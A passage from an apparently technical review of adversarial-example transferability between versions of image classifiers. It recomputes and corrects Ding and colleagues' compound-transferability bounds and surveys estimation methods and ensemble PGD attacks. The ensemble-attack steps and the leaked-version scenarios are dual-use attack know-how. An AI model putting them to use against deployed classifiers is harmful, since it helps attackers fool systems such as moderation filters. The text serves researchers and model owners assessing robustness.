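The proof uses the fact that every negative input has $x < \delta$. Suppose version 1's boundary rises from left to right, so that the model labels everything below it $+$. To the left of $\delta$, this boundary is never higher than it is at $\delta$, so version 1's attackable region lies entirely below that height. Version 2's boundary falls from left to right, and its attackable region lies entirely above its boundary's height at $\delta$. If the two boundaries cross to the right of $\delta$, the rising one is below the falling one at $\delta$, so the two regions can't overlap.

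If both boundaries slope the same way, both regions contain the same corner of the input space, so they overlap. Ding and colleagues point out that two added points chosen at random fall on the same side of the $x$-axis half the time, which produces this overlap. Random choice fails more often than that, because even points on opposite sides work only if they make the boundaries cross in the right place.

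The theorem is correct as a statement about lines, but the training method as described can't satisfy the theorem's condition. The boundary is equally far from both hulls. An added positive point can move the positive hull closer to the negative disc but not farther away, so the boundary crosses the $x$-axis at or to the left of zero. Two such lines with opposite slopes can only cross at $x \leq 0$, but the theorem requires them to cross to the right of $\delta$.

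A point with the label $-$ would work. With $c = 100$, placing it at about $(-94.8, 27.8)$ gives the boundary $y = 7(x - 0.1)$, which Ding and colleagues use for version 1 in their numerical example. But an owner who can add negative points could more simply add one at $(-98.8, 0)$, which puts a vertical boundary at $x = 0.1$ and leaves the model with no attackable region. The definitions and areas hold however the owner obtained the boundaries, so the numerical example still shows how the measure behaves. But it is not good evidence that adding positive points separates versions, so that claim needs separate support from their experiments on neural networks.

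*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) seems to rule out disjoint regions. It models the inputs as the output of a generator and proves that two accurate classifiers share adversarial perturbations. The theorem gives a lower bound on how often adversarial perturbations exist. Requiring one perturbation to fool both classifiers lowers this bound by at most twice the rate at which they disagree. If each classifier is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, they disagree on at most 2%, so the bound falls by at most 4 percentage points.

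The two results are compatible because they use different definitions of an attack. In the two-dimensional setting, an attacker can also change both versions' labels at once by moving a negative input from $(-100, 0)$ to $(5, 0)$. Ding and colleagues don't count this as an attack, since the correct label at $(5, 0)$ is $+$. Their attackable regions are disjoint only because the setting fixes a correct label for every point, including points far from any data. With images, researchers usually assume that a small perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged, so one that changes both models' labels counts as an attack on both.

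### The numerical example, recomputed

Ding and colleagues illustrate the bound on compound transferability with $c = 100$, $y_{\lim} = 30$, $\delta = 0.1$ and boundaries of slope $k = 7$. For a rising boundary $y = kx - b$, the attackable region has two parts: a triangle to the left of $-\delta$, and a thin trapezoid in the strip between 0 and $\delta$. Its area is

$$S(AR) = \frac{(y_{\lim} - k\delta - b)^2}{2k} + \delta\Big(y_{\lim} - b + \frac{k\delta}{2}\Big).$$

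Version 1 has the boundary $y = 7(x - 0.1)$, so $b = 0.7$. The triangle has an area of $28.6^2/14 = 58.43$ and the trapezoid has an area of $0.1 \times 29.65 = 2.97$, for a total of 61.39 (summed before rounding). Version 2 has the mirror-image boundary $y = -7(x - 0.1)$ and the same area. The two lines cross at $(0.1, 0)$, so version 1's region lies below the $x$-axis and version 2's lies above it. The regions don't overlap, so their combined area is 122.78.

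Version 3's boundary is parallel to version 1's but 12 units lower, so $b = 12.7$. Its region has an area of $16.6^2/14 + 0.1 \times 17.65 = 21.45$, and all of it lies inside $U$. The compound transferability is $21.45 / 122.78 = 0.17$.

For a longer sequence, the appendix uses boundaries that are alternately parallel to those of version 1 and version 2. It divides the maximum shift of 12 into equal steps, one for each pair of versions after the first. Version 3 has the smallest shift and therefore the largest region of the later versions, so its score is the upper bound for the whole sequence.

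| Number of versions | Shift of version 3 | Area of its region | Bound, recomputed | Bound in the appendix | Bound in the main table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 21.45 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 6 | 38.85 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 4 | 45.79 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 3 | 49.48 | 0.40 | 0.40 | not given |

The appendix is right. The main table seems to omit the value for 6 versions, 0.32, and to list the values for 8 and 10 versions under 6 and 8. This error makes the construction look slightly worse than it is.

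The paper also describes the order of the versions in two ways. In the main text, version 3 has a very small region and later regions grow, and the owner doesn't need to know in advance how many versions there will be. In the appendix, the regions shrink over time, and the size of each step depends on the total number of versions, which the owner doesn't know. The owner can get the same bounds with the main text's order by using shifts of 12, 6, 4 and 3 for successive pairs.

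### Why the third version scores well

Version 3's attackable region lies inside version 1's because its boundary is parallel to version 1's and lower. Every negative input that fools version 3 therefore also fools version 1, so an attacker who kept version 1 can find all of these inputs among those that fool it. The score is low because version 3 has fewer weaknesses of this kind.

The directional score to version 3 is $21.45/61.39 = 0.35$ from version 1 and 0 from version 2, and the compound score of 0.17 is the average of the two. An attacker who has both versions therefore gets a lower score than one who has only version 1, even though attacking version 3 is no harder for them. The score is lower because version 2 adds 61.39 units of useless inputs to the denominator.

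An attacker could also choose which inputs to submit. The inputs that fool version 3 are exactly the negative inputs that lie more than $12/\sqrt{50} \approx 1.70$ past version 1's boundary, so if the attacker submits only those, every attack on version 3 succeeds. The attacker may not know this threshold, but attacking with high-confidence errors is standard advice, as Biggio and colleagues explain. Doing so here would raise the success rate well above 0.35.

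Moving the boundary down shrinks the attackable region, but it also makes the model label more positive inputs as negative. The definition leaves out these opposite errors, whose area grows from about 67 for version 1 to about 130 for version 3. This growth helps any attacker who wants the label $-$, such as a user who wants a moderation system to block someone else's permitted picture.

The original model, trained without any added point, has the boundary $x = 0$. Its attackable region is only the strip between 0 and 0.1, with an area of 6. As a third version, it would have a compound score of 0.05, lower than version 3's. The first two versions do not share weaknesses in this example, but each has ten times the attackable area of the original model they replace.

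The compound score can be low even for a model the attacker already has. Suppose version 3 leaks and, after a fourth version, the owner deploys version 3 again as version 5. The union $U$ still covers only the first two regions, so the compound score is again 0.17, although the attacker has the exact parameters and can succeed every time. Redeploying version 1 would give a score of 0.50. No later version in this example can score higher than that, because each one's region fits inside one of two equal halves of $U$.

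A milder form of the problem affects the sequence itself. If the regions grow over time, as in the main text, version 3's region lies inside version 5's. Every input that fools version 3 then also fools version 5, so the directional score is 1, but the compound score for version 5 is only 0.32. In the appendix's order with six versions, the directional score from version 3 to version 5 is $21.45/38.85 = 0.55$, and the compound score is 0.17. An owner should therefore check the directional score from each leaked version as well as the compound score.

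A perturbation budget would change these figures again. If the attacker starts from inputs like those in the negative training disc, the nearest part of version 1's region is about 98.1 away and the nearest part of version 3's is about 99.8 away. With a budget of 99, the attacker can fool version 1 with some inputs but can't reach version 3's region, so the transfer rate is zero, not the 0.35 given by the ratio of areas. With a budget below 98, the attacker can't reach either region, so there are no attacks to transfer.

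### Union, intersection and coverage

An invented example with more overlap shows what a single ratio leaves out. Its input space is divided into numbered cells of equal size. Version 1's attackable region is cells 1 to 20, and version 2's is cells 11 to 30. The new version's region has 16 cells: 1 and 2, 11 to 18, 21 to 23, and 31 to 33.

| What the attacker submits | Cells in the pool | Cells that fool the new version | Success rate | Share of the new version's region |
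|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything that fools version 1 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 10/16 |
| Anything that fools version 2 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 11/16 |
| Anything that fools at least one | 30 | 13 | 0.43 | 13/16 |
| Only what fools both | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 8/16 |

An attacker with both versions can reach 13 of the new version's 16 weak cells, compared with 10 or 11 for an attacker with only one. But the compound transferability as Ding and colleagues define it, shown in the third row, is lower than either directional score, so by this measure the attacker with both versions seems worse off. The cautious attacker in the last row has a pool of only ten cells but succeeds on eight.

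The last column is coverage, the share of the new version's attackable region that the earlier versions reveal:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{S(AR_i \cap U)}{S(AR_i)} .$$

Coverage has the same numerator as compound transferability but divides by the area of the new version's region. Compound transferability is analogous to precision, the share of submitted inputs that work, and coverage to recall, the share of working inputs that the attacker can find. Another leaked version can never lower coverage, because $U$ cannot shrink and $AR_i$ stays the same, but it can raise or lower compound transferability.

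The union can also score higher than the single versions. If the first two regions stay the same but the new version's region is cells 1 to 8 and 21 to 28, each source scores 8/20, or 0.40, and the union scores 16/30, or 0.53. None of the ten cells that fool both earlier versions fool the new one. These cells appear only once in the union, so they make up a third of it, but they make up half of each source's region.

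The union can score higher than both sources only if inputs in their shared region succeed less often than the better source's inputs do overall. If the two regions don't overlap, the union's score is the average of the two directional scores, weighted by area. Inputs that fool several models should normally transfer better than inputs that fool one, since they are less likely to depend on one model's peculiarities. If so, the union should usually score below the better source, and the intersection above it.

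The right measure depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. An attacker whose account is closed after one failed attempt needs a high success rate, so the intersection matters most. An attacker who can try thousands of inputs and needs only one to succeed benefits from coverage. An owner choosing a replacement would also want to know the coverage and the size of the new region. In the two-dimensional example, version 3's region is about a third the size of version 1's, but version 1 alone covers all of it. A replacement with a region of the same size and a coverage of zero would have a better compound score, 0, but just as many weaknesses for an attacker to find by other means.

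An owner testing a model before release also aims for coverage. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that a tester should use several source models whose regions overlap as little as possible, since a second source adds little if it fails in the same places as the first. In the cells example, version 2's region contains 11 of the new version's weak cells, but eight of them are already in version 1's region, so version 2 adds only three. Neither source covers cells 31 to 33.

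Mapping the overlap directly is infeasible for real models, so Cox and Bunzel suggest centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a substitute. CKA compares how two networks' internal activations vary over the same inputs and gives a score between 0 and 1. They recommend using more than two source models, with at least one scoring high against the target and at least one scoring low. They suggest starting with thresholds of about 0.55 for high and 0.35 for low, since most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 against each other.

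They expect similar sources to share more of the target's attackable region, while dissimilar ones may reveal parts that the similar ones miss. They report no experiment testing whether the rule increases coverage. The formal rule also compares each source only with the target, so two sources that pass could still reveal the same cells. An owner with a series of leaked versions doesn't get to choose the sources. These versions will often be similar to the replacement and to each other, so the first would tend to reveal a lot and each later one would tend to add less.

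## Estimating the size of an attackable region

Ding and colleagues define transferability as a ratio of areas. Researchers can calculate these areas by hand in two dimensions, but have to estimate them for a network with thousands of inputs. They first have to decide what to estimate, because people use "the fraction of adversarial inputs" to mean three different things.

### Three fractions

The misclassified volume is the share of all possible inputs that the model gets wrong. It is meaningful when every possible input has a correct answer. ACAS Xu, for example, is a set of 45 small networks that steer aircraft away from collisions. Each takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and nearly any combination could occur in flight. Image classifiers don't meet this condition, because almost every possible 32 by 32 colour image looks like static and has no correct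 label.

The local success share belongs to one input $x$ and one budget. It is the chance that a random allowed perturbation fools the model:

$$p(x) = \Pr_{\delta}\big[\, f(x+\delta) \neq y \,\big].$$

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) proposes this as a measure of robustness. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) extends it to a whole network by also averaging over inputs.

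The vulnerable share is the fraction of inputs for which at least one allowed perturbation succeeds. Papers on defences usually report its complement, called robust or adversarial accuracy.

The vulnerable share can be 100% while the local success share is practically zero. In the earlier linear model with 3,072 inputs, the best attack moves the score by 4.6. If the model's weights are all the same size and every test input has a score 1 away from the boundary, the attacker can fool the model on all of them. But if each pixel changes by a random amount within the budget, the changes mostly cancel out, and the change in score has a standard deviation of only 0.048. Reaching the boundary requires a change of 1, which is 21 standard deviations, so the local success share is below $10^{-90}$.

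In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2023) imagine a defence that removes 99% of the successful perturbations around every input. The local success share falls a hundredfold, but the vulnerable share stays at 100%, so most researchers would call the defence broken.

An attacker who can compute gradients needs only one successful perturbation, so for a single model the vulnerable share matters more than the size of the attackable region. Webb and colleagues similarly concede that, against a capable adversary, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are. But the vulnerable share doesn't measure whether two versions fail on the same perturbations, so checking that requires comparing their attackable regions.

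### Uniform sampling

The obvious way to estimate $p(x)$ is to draw $n$ random perturbations and compute the fraction that succeed. The relative error is about one over the square root of the number of successes, so an error of 10% requires about 100 successes, which takes about $100/p(x)$ draws.

If no draw succeeds, the result is only an upper bound. The chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest $p$ that the data allow at 95% confidence:

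$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. A million draws without a success show that $p$ is below about 3 in a million. That is still compatible with an input that any gradient attack would break, as in the linear example, where one success would take more than $10^{90}$ draws.

A single success, on the other hand, proves that the input is vulnerable.

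### Multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues avoid this problem by using multilevel splitting, a technique that physicists developed around 1950 to estimate how rarely particles pass through a barrier. It needs a number $s$ that measures how close an input is to making the model fail. For an untargeted attack, they use the largest logit of any wrong label minus the logit of the correct label, so the model fails when $s \geq 0$. For a targeted attack, $s$ can be the logit of the attacker's chosen label minus the largest other logit.

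The procedure, with the settings they used in their first experiment, is:

1. Draw $N = 10{,}000$ random perturbations and compute $s$ for each.
2. Set a level $L_1$ that the top 10% reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the budget or takes $s$ below $L_1$. This spreads the copies over the whole region above the level.
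5. Set a higher level $L_2$ that the top 10% of the new points reach, and repeat until the level gets to zero.

Each stage estimates the chance of reaching one level from the level before, and the local success share is the product:

$$p = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr\big[\, s \geq L_k \;\big|\; s \geq L_{k-1} \,\big], \qquad L_0 = -\infty, \quad L_K = 0.$$

Eight stages at 10% each multiply to $10^{-8}$. They require about $8 \times 10^7$ network evaluations, while uniform sampling would need $10^{10}$ for an expected 100 successes. If the true share is zero, the levels never reach zero, so the procedure stops once the running product falls below a threshold. In one experiment, the threshold was $e^{-250}$, about $10^{-109}$.

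The first test of splitting used a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal methods had already settled whether each of 500 safety properties could fail, and found that 172 could. Uniform sampling with $10^{10}$ draws missed eight of the 172. Splitting found failures for all 172 and took about three seconds per property, compared with three minutes for uniform sampling.

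The method uses only the network's outputs, so it works on much larger models. On a DenseNet with about two million parameters, trained on small photographs in 100 classes, one estimate took between five and fifteen minutes. The estimates agreed with uniform sampling wherever uniform sampling had enough samples to work. For rarer failures there was nothing to compare them with, so their accuracy has to be judged by how little they vary between runs and whether they settle as the number of steps grows. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, turned a similar procedure into a test of whether $p$ is below a chosen level, with guarantees that hold for a finite number of samples.

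The product is unbiased only if each stage samples its region perfectly. In practice, the random steps leave the copies partly correlated, and the copies may never reach a separate pocket of failures if no survivor starts near it. The estimate is then too low. Keeping the top 10% at each stage introduced less bias than keeping 25% or 50%.

### Counting and proven bounds

Formal verification starts from the same yes/no question as the vulnerable share. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) defines a verifier as a tool that either proves a network keeps the correct label for every perturbation within the budget or returns a perturbation that changes the label. The returned perturbation may be the only one or one of billions, and *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises such answers as too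 uninformative because they don't distinguish these cases.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, count the inputs on which a network fails. They start with a box that contains all the inputs of interest and use a verifier to check whether it contains any failures, and then whether it contains any correct inputs. A box with no failures adds nothing to the count, and a box with no correct inputs is counted in full. Otherwise they cut the box in half and repeat both checks on each half. On a toy network with two inputs, each rounded to two decimals, they counted 8,951 failures among 10,201 points.

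The result is the misclassified volume if the box covers the whole input space, or the local success share if it covers only the budget around one input. The count is exact in both cases, but Marzari and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems. The count took between three and four hours for networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, and with five inputs it had not finished after 24 hours.

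Their faster method gives an interval instead. It repeatedly cuts the box so that about half of a sample of known failures lies on each side, and keeps one side at random, until the remaining failures can be counted exactly and quickly. It then scales that count up to the whole box and reduces it slightly to guard against overestimates. The lowest result from 350 repetitions is a lower bound on the share of failures, with at most a $2^{-7}$ (0.8%) probability of being wrong. Counting correct inputs in the same way gives an upper bound.

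For a network with ten inputs, the interval was 74.3% to 77.2% after five hours. For one of the ACAS Xu networks, which have six hidden layers of 50 units, it was 2.4% to 5.2% after four hours. The paper gives each interval 99% confidence. Since either end can be wrong, the guarantee that both ends are correct is strictly 98.4%.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, obtain bounds that are certain, apart from rounding errors in the arithmetic. They also cut the input space into boxes, but for each box they only compute limits on the network's output, by carrying a lower and an upper limit through the layers. Some boxes turn out to contain only failures and some only correct inputs. The rest stay undecided, and the algorithm cuts them further. At any moment,

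$$\Pr[\text{boxes with only failures}] \;\leq\; p \;\leq\; 1 - \Pr[\text{boxes with only correct inputs}].$$

The two bounds get closer to $p$ as the boxes get smaller. In an ACAS Xu case study, computing the bounds took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool.

Dividing the input space into boxes works for five inputs, but cutting each of the 3,072 pixel values in a small colour photograph once would make about $10^{925}$ boxes. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, therefore split on the network's internal units. A ReLU unit leaves a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Once the algorithm assumes the sign of the unit's input, the unit is linear and the bounds tighten. The number of such splits depends on the network and not directly on the number of pixels. They report that the method outperforms earlier ones on problems with medium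 and high input dimension, including MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. The probability of each branch is easy to compute if the random inputs follow a normal distribution. For other distributions it may need sampling, which makes the bounds less certain.

This is real progress, but it isn't yet enough to compare image classifiers. With a proven upper bound of 0.1%, the local success share could still be anywhere between zero and 0.1%. To compute a transferability ratio, an owner needs a lower bound above zero on the size of the source's region, which is very hard to get when the share is $10^{-20}$ or less.

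### Counting directions around an input

Tramèr and colleagues measured size differently, by counting the directions at right angles to one another that lead to a misclassification. Their method assumes that the loss is linear near $x$, with gradient $g$, and that the model fails once the loss has risen by $\gamma$. The best perturbation within an $L_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by $\varepsilon \|g\|$, so an attack needs only the fraction

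$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon \|g\|}$$

of the best possible rise. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the step size of PGD.) A step of length $\varepsilon$ in a given direction succeeds if the cosine between that direction and the gradient is at least $\alpha$.

Suppose $k$ orthogonal directions succeed, with cosines $c_1, \dots, c_k$. The squared cosines between one vector and a set of orthogonal directions add up to at most 1. Each is at least $\alpha^2$, so

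$$k\alpha^2 \leq c_1^2 + \dots + c_k^2 \leq 1, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad k \leq \frac{1}{\alpha^2}.$$

The bound can be reached. Take any $k$ orthogonal directions and rotate them together until the gradient makes the same angle with each. Every cosine is then $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is at least $\alpha$ as long as $k \leq 1/\alpha^2$. Since a space of $d$ dimensions has only $d$ orthogonal directions, the maximum is

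$$k = \min\Big(\Big\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \Big\rfloor,\; d\Big).$$

For an input 0.5 from a flat boundary, a budget of 1 gives $\alpha = 0.5$ and four directions. Doubling the budget gives sixteen.

The paper prints $\alpha$ as $\varepsilon\|g\|/\gamma$, but it should be the inverse, $\gamma/(\varepsilon\|g\|)$. The printed value is above 1 whenever the attack has a larger perturbation budget than it needs, and the theorem covers only values up to 1. An informal remark beside it also reverses how the number of directions depends on $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$. The number falls as $\gamma$ grows and rises as $\varepsilon$ grows.

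Nobody knows $\gamma$ in advance, so the researchers tried several values for each input and kept the one that caused the most misclassifications. They then tested the directions on a second model. The table gives their averages on MNIST. In both experiments, the source and target models had different architectures of the same general kind.

| | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
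|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal directions that fool the source | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Of these, directions that also fool the target | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random points in the subspace that fool the source | 99% | 80% |
| Random points in the subspace that fool the target | 89% | 63% |

More than half of the directions transfer between the fully connected networks, and about 15% between the convolutional ones. Yet 63% of random points in the convolutional subspace fool the target. The paper doesn't describe how the points were drawn, but the method probably explains this difference. If the loss is linear, only about one in six points drawn evenly from a 44-dimensional subspace would fool the source, because half of them lower the loss. Mixtures of the directions with positive weights would always fool it, and they lie much closer to the gradient than any single direction does. Because the reported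 percentages are high, Tramèr and colleagues probably used positive mixtures, in which case their figures describe the part of the subspace around the gradient.

Two other experiments also found that only some of the directions that fool the source model transfer to the target. A search confined to the area where the source network is exactly linear found an average of 2.58 directions per input, and an average of 0.45 per input transferred. A test on Android malware, where each direction is a separate group of at most ten features, found 42 groups per program that fooled the source, and 22 of these also fooled the target.

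The number of successful directions is a poor guide to the volume of the attackable region. For an MNIST input with 44 successful directions and a flat boundary, only about one in 100,000 random perturbations of full length would fool the model. In the four-direction example above, with 3,072 dimensions, the share is below $10^{-190}$.

### Adversarial sparsity

Olivier and Raj measure how far an attacker would have to search from a random starting point to fool the model. For an $L_2$ budget, they pick a random direction $u$ and find the smallest angle $\varphi$ such that some perturbation within $\varphi$ of $u$ fools the model. Adversarial sparsity is the average of $\varphi$ over many choices of $u$. For an $L_\infty$ budget, they shift every pixel up or down at random by the full budget, put the pixels in a random order, and find how many pixels, taken in that order, the attacker must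 be free to reverse to fool the model. In both cases, higher sparsity should mean fewer successful perturbations.

To compute it, they choose 100 random directions and run a binary search over the angle for each. Every step of the search runs PGD, with an extra projection that keeps the perturbation within the current angle of $u$. If the attack succeeds, the next angle is smaller, and if it fails, larger. One input takes a few seconds on a small network. The angles varied little between directions, with a standard deviation below 0.022, which puts the margin of error for one input at about ±0.004. (The paper says ±0.002, which is one standard error.)

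They average only over inputs where some perturbation succeeds. The table shows part of their results for CIFAR-10, with perturbation budgets of 0.5 in $L_2$ and 8/255 in $L_\infty$. The rows for adversarial training combine two models, one trained for each norm.

| Model | Adversarial accuracy ($L_\infty$) | $L_2$ sparsity (radians) | $L_\infty$ sparsity (pixel values) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no defence | 0% | 0.180 | 56.8 |
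| ResNet-18, JPEG compression of inputs | 0% | 0.161 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-18, training on patchworks of images | 0% | 0.272 | 105 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 47.2% | 0.553 | 277 |
| Much larger network, adversarial training with augmented data | 65.8% | 0.545 | 202 |

The first three models have equally poor adversarial accuracy but differ in sparsity. JPEG compression seems to remove some $L_\infty$ perturbations but no $L_2$ ones. Among the robust models, the more accurate one has lower $L_\infty$ sparsity. Olivier and Raj suggest that improved training protects the inputs that already had few successful perturbations, which leaves the inputs with more of them in the average.

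Converting sparsity into a volume requires an assumption about the region's shape. Olivier and Raj assume the region consists of many separate patches of similar size, and say that comparing two models is valid only if their patches are about equally large. Their example is a model that fails on exactly half of all perturbations. Its sparsity would be zero from half the starting directions and could be large from the others, so the average would not indicate the region's size.

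The estimated size depends heavily on how the successful perturbations are assumed to be arranged. If they are isolated points scattered evenly among the corners of the $L_\infty$ budget, a sparsity of $m$ means that a fraction of roughly $2^{-m}$ of the corners succeeds. This gives about $10^{-17}$ for the undefended ResNet-18 and $10^{-83}$ for the adversarially trained one. If the boundary is flat and every pixel counts equally, the same two sparsities correspond to 18% and about 3 in 10 million. Both assumptions rank the models in the same order, but the sizes differ by many orders of magnitude. Sparsity can therefore help an owner decide which of two versions has fewer weaknesses, but it shouldn't be used to calculate a ratio of areas. PGD can also miss a perturbation that exists, which makes the sparsity too high and the region look smaller than it is.

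### Overlaps in a set of models

Splitting can be adapted to a series of leaked model versions, though none of these methods was designed for that purpose. For each model, it estimates the region's size and produces a set of points spread over it, which is enough to estimate every overlap between the models' regions.

The owner first fixes an original input, a budget and the label the attacker wants for all versions. Splitting on version $i$ then gives the size $q_i$ of its region within the budget and a sample of points from that region. The owner runs each point through all the other versions and records which versions it fools. The fraction of version 1's points that fool version 2 estimates the directional transferability $T_{12}$, and $q_1 T_{12}$ estimates the size of the overlap. Sampling from version 2 gives a second estimate of this overlap, $q_2 T_{21}$. If the two estimates differ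 by more than sampling error can explain, at least one of the samplers has missed part of its region.

Simply pooling the samples would give the wrong answer for the union, because points that fool several earlier versions would count several times. The remedy is to divide each point's weight by the number $c(x)$ of earlier versions it fools. With $h(x) = 1$ if the point fools the new version and 0 if it doesn't,

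$$\text{compound transferability} \approx \frac{\sum_i q_i \, \mathrm{mean}_i\big[h(x)/c(x)\big]}{\sum_i q_i \, \mathrm{mean}_i\big[1/c(x)\big]},$$

where $\mathrm{mean}_i$ averages over the sample from version $i$. The denominator estimates the size of the union.

This works in the earlier example with numbered cells. Versions 1 and 2 each have 20 weak cells and share 10 of them, so the average of $1/c$ is 0.75 for each version, and the denominator is $15 + 15 = 30$, the true size of the union. The numerator is $6 + 7 = 13$, which gives the correct score of 13/30, or 0.43. Pooling without the correction gives 21/40, or 0.53. To score a cautious attacker, the owner keeps only the points that fool every earlier version and counts how many of them also fool the new one.

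With many original inputs, it is better to score each input and then average the scores. Olivier and Raj found that sparsity varies between inputs by almost as much as its average value, so the few most vulnerable inputs could outweigh all the others in a sum of volumes.

If the overlap is small, it may contain none of the sampled points. The rule from uniform sampling still gives a limit in that case. If none of 10,000 independent points from version 1's attackable region fools version 2, the directional transferability is below about 0.0003 at 95% confidence. Points from splitting are correlated, so the real limit is higher. The owner can also run splitting directly on the overlap, using the smaller of the two models' values of $s$, which is at least zero only when both models fail. For networks with a handful of inputs, the method of Boetius and colleagues could bound directional transferability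 with certainty, because it allows minimums and ratios of probabilities, and directional transferability is such a ratio.

The method used to find adversarial points affects the estimate of how much of the region the model versions share. Uniform sampling is unbiased but finds nothing if the region is too small. Splitting tends to miss isolated pockets, and if these are peculiar to one model, as seems likely, the sample will overstate the overlap. Gradient-aligned directions also overstate it, because they cover only the area around the source's gradient, where a target with a similar gradient is most likely to fail too. PGD moves towards points with a high loss, so the share of its points that transfer is a measure of the attack rather than of the region.

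Even a perfect sample from the region differs from what an attacker would send, because in high dimensions almost all of the region's volume lies just past the boundary. Suppose two versions have parallel flat boundaries in 3,072 dimensions, at distances of 0.50 and 0.51 from the input, and the $L_2$ budget is 1. Only about one in a billion of the perturbations that fool version 1 also fool version 2. Transferability from version 1 to version 2 is therefore practically zero when measured by volume, even though an attacker who takes a step of length 1 along version 1's gradient fools both.

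## Why attacks built on several models transfer better

An attacker who holds several leaked versions of a model can use an ensemble attack to search directly for an input that fools all of them, without first mapping the inputs that fool each one. Such an input is more likely to fool the replacement than one computed on a single version, for much the same reason that a classifier trained on many examples is more likely to be right about a new one.

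### The attack step by step

An ensemble attack is PGD with a loss that combines several models. At each step, the attacker does the following:

1. Run the current image through all $n$ source models.
2. Combine their outputs into a single loss.
3. Backpropagate through all the models to get the gradient of this loss with respect to the image.
4. Take the usual PGD step with this gradient.

There are three common ways to combine the outputs. Let $z_i(x)$ be the logits of model $i$ and $p_i(x)$ the probability it gives to the correct label $y$. The attacker can average the losses, the logits or the probabilities:

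$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_i(x), \qquad -\log \mathrm{softmax}_y\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i(x)\Big), \qquad -\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(x)\Big).$$

The attacker raises the chosen quantity. For a targeted attack, they replace $y$ with the label they want and lower it.

The three averages weight the models differently. With two labels, model $i$'s decision depends on the gap between its two logits, and the combined gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of these gaps. Differentiating the formulas gives weights proportional to $1 - p_i$ for losses, 1 for logits and $p_i(1-p_i)$ for probabilities.

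| Probability the model gives to the correct label | Weight when averaging losses | Weight when averaging logits | Weight when averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 |

In an untargeted attack, averaging the losses therefore gives the most weight to models that the attack has already fooled. In a targeted attack, the probability in the first column refers to the label the attacker wants, so the models that assign that label the lowest probability get the most weight, as they should. Averaging the logits weights every model equally, although models with larger logits still tend to dominate.

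The attack goes back to Yanpei Liu and colleagues in 2017. Later papers disagree about which average they used. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, credit them with averaging losses, while Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, list theirs as the prediction-based version. Yang and colleagues themselves average the logits, which they consider simple and effective. (Their printed formula has the sum outside the loss, but their algorithm averages the logits first, which is the correct order.)

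### Transfer as generalisation

An ensemble attack fits a perturbation to a sample of source models in the hope that it will work on a new target model, much as training fits a model to sample data so that it will work on new data. A perturbation computed on only one source model can overfit, meaning it exploits some peculiarity of that model.

An invented example shows how much extra source models can help. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 candidate perturbations. Ten of them each fool 90% of all models trained for the task, and the other 990 each fool 50%. About 504 candidates will fool a single source model, and one chosen at random from those will fool a new model 51% of the time. If the attacker keeps only candidates that fool ten independent source models, about 3.5 of the good ones and one of the others remain, and the success rate rises to 81%. Gradient attacks construct perturbations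 instead of filtering a list, but they benefit in the same way. The calculation assumes that the ten source models are independent. If they were near-copies, testing on the last nine would barely raise the success rate.

Yao and colleagues turned the analogy into a theory. They imagine that training draws each model's parameters $\theta$ from a probability distribution. For an input $x$ with the label $y$, the population risk $L_P$ is the average loss over that whole distribution, and the empirical risk $L_E$ is the average over the $n$ sources the attacker has:

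$$L_P(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big], \qquad L_E(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_{\theta_i}(x), y).$$

The attacker would like the point $x^*$ within the budget that maximises $L_P$, but can only compute $L_E$, and so finds a point $\hat x$ that maximises that instead. The transferability error is the difference in population risk:

$$TE = L_P(x^*) - L_P(\hat x).$$

It is zero if the attacker has found the most transferable perturbation there is, and otherwise positive. Yao and colleagues show that it is at most twice the largest gap between the two risks at any input. To see why, split the error into three parts:

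$$TE = \big[L_P(x^*) - L_E(x^*)\big] + \big[L_E(x^*) - L_E(\hat x)\big] + \big[L_E(\hat x) - L_P(\hat x)\big].$$

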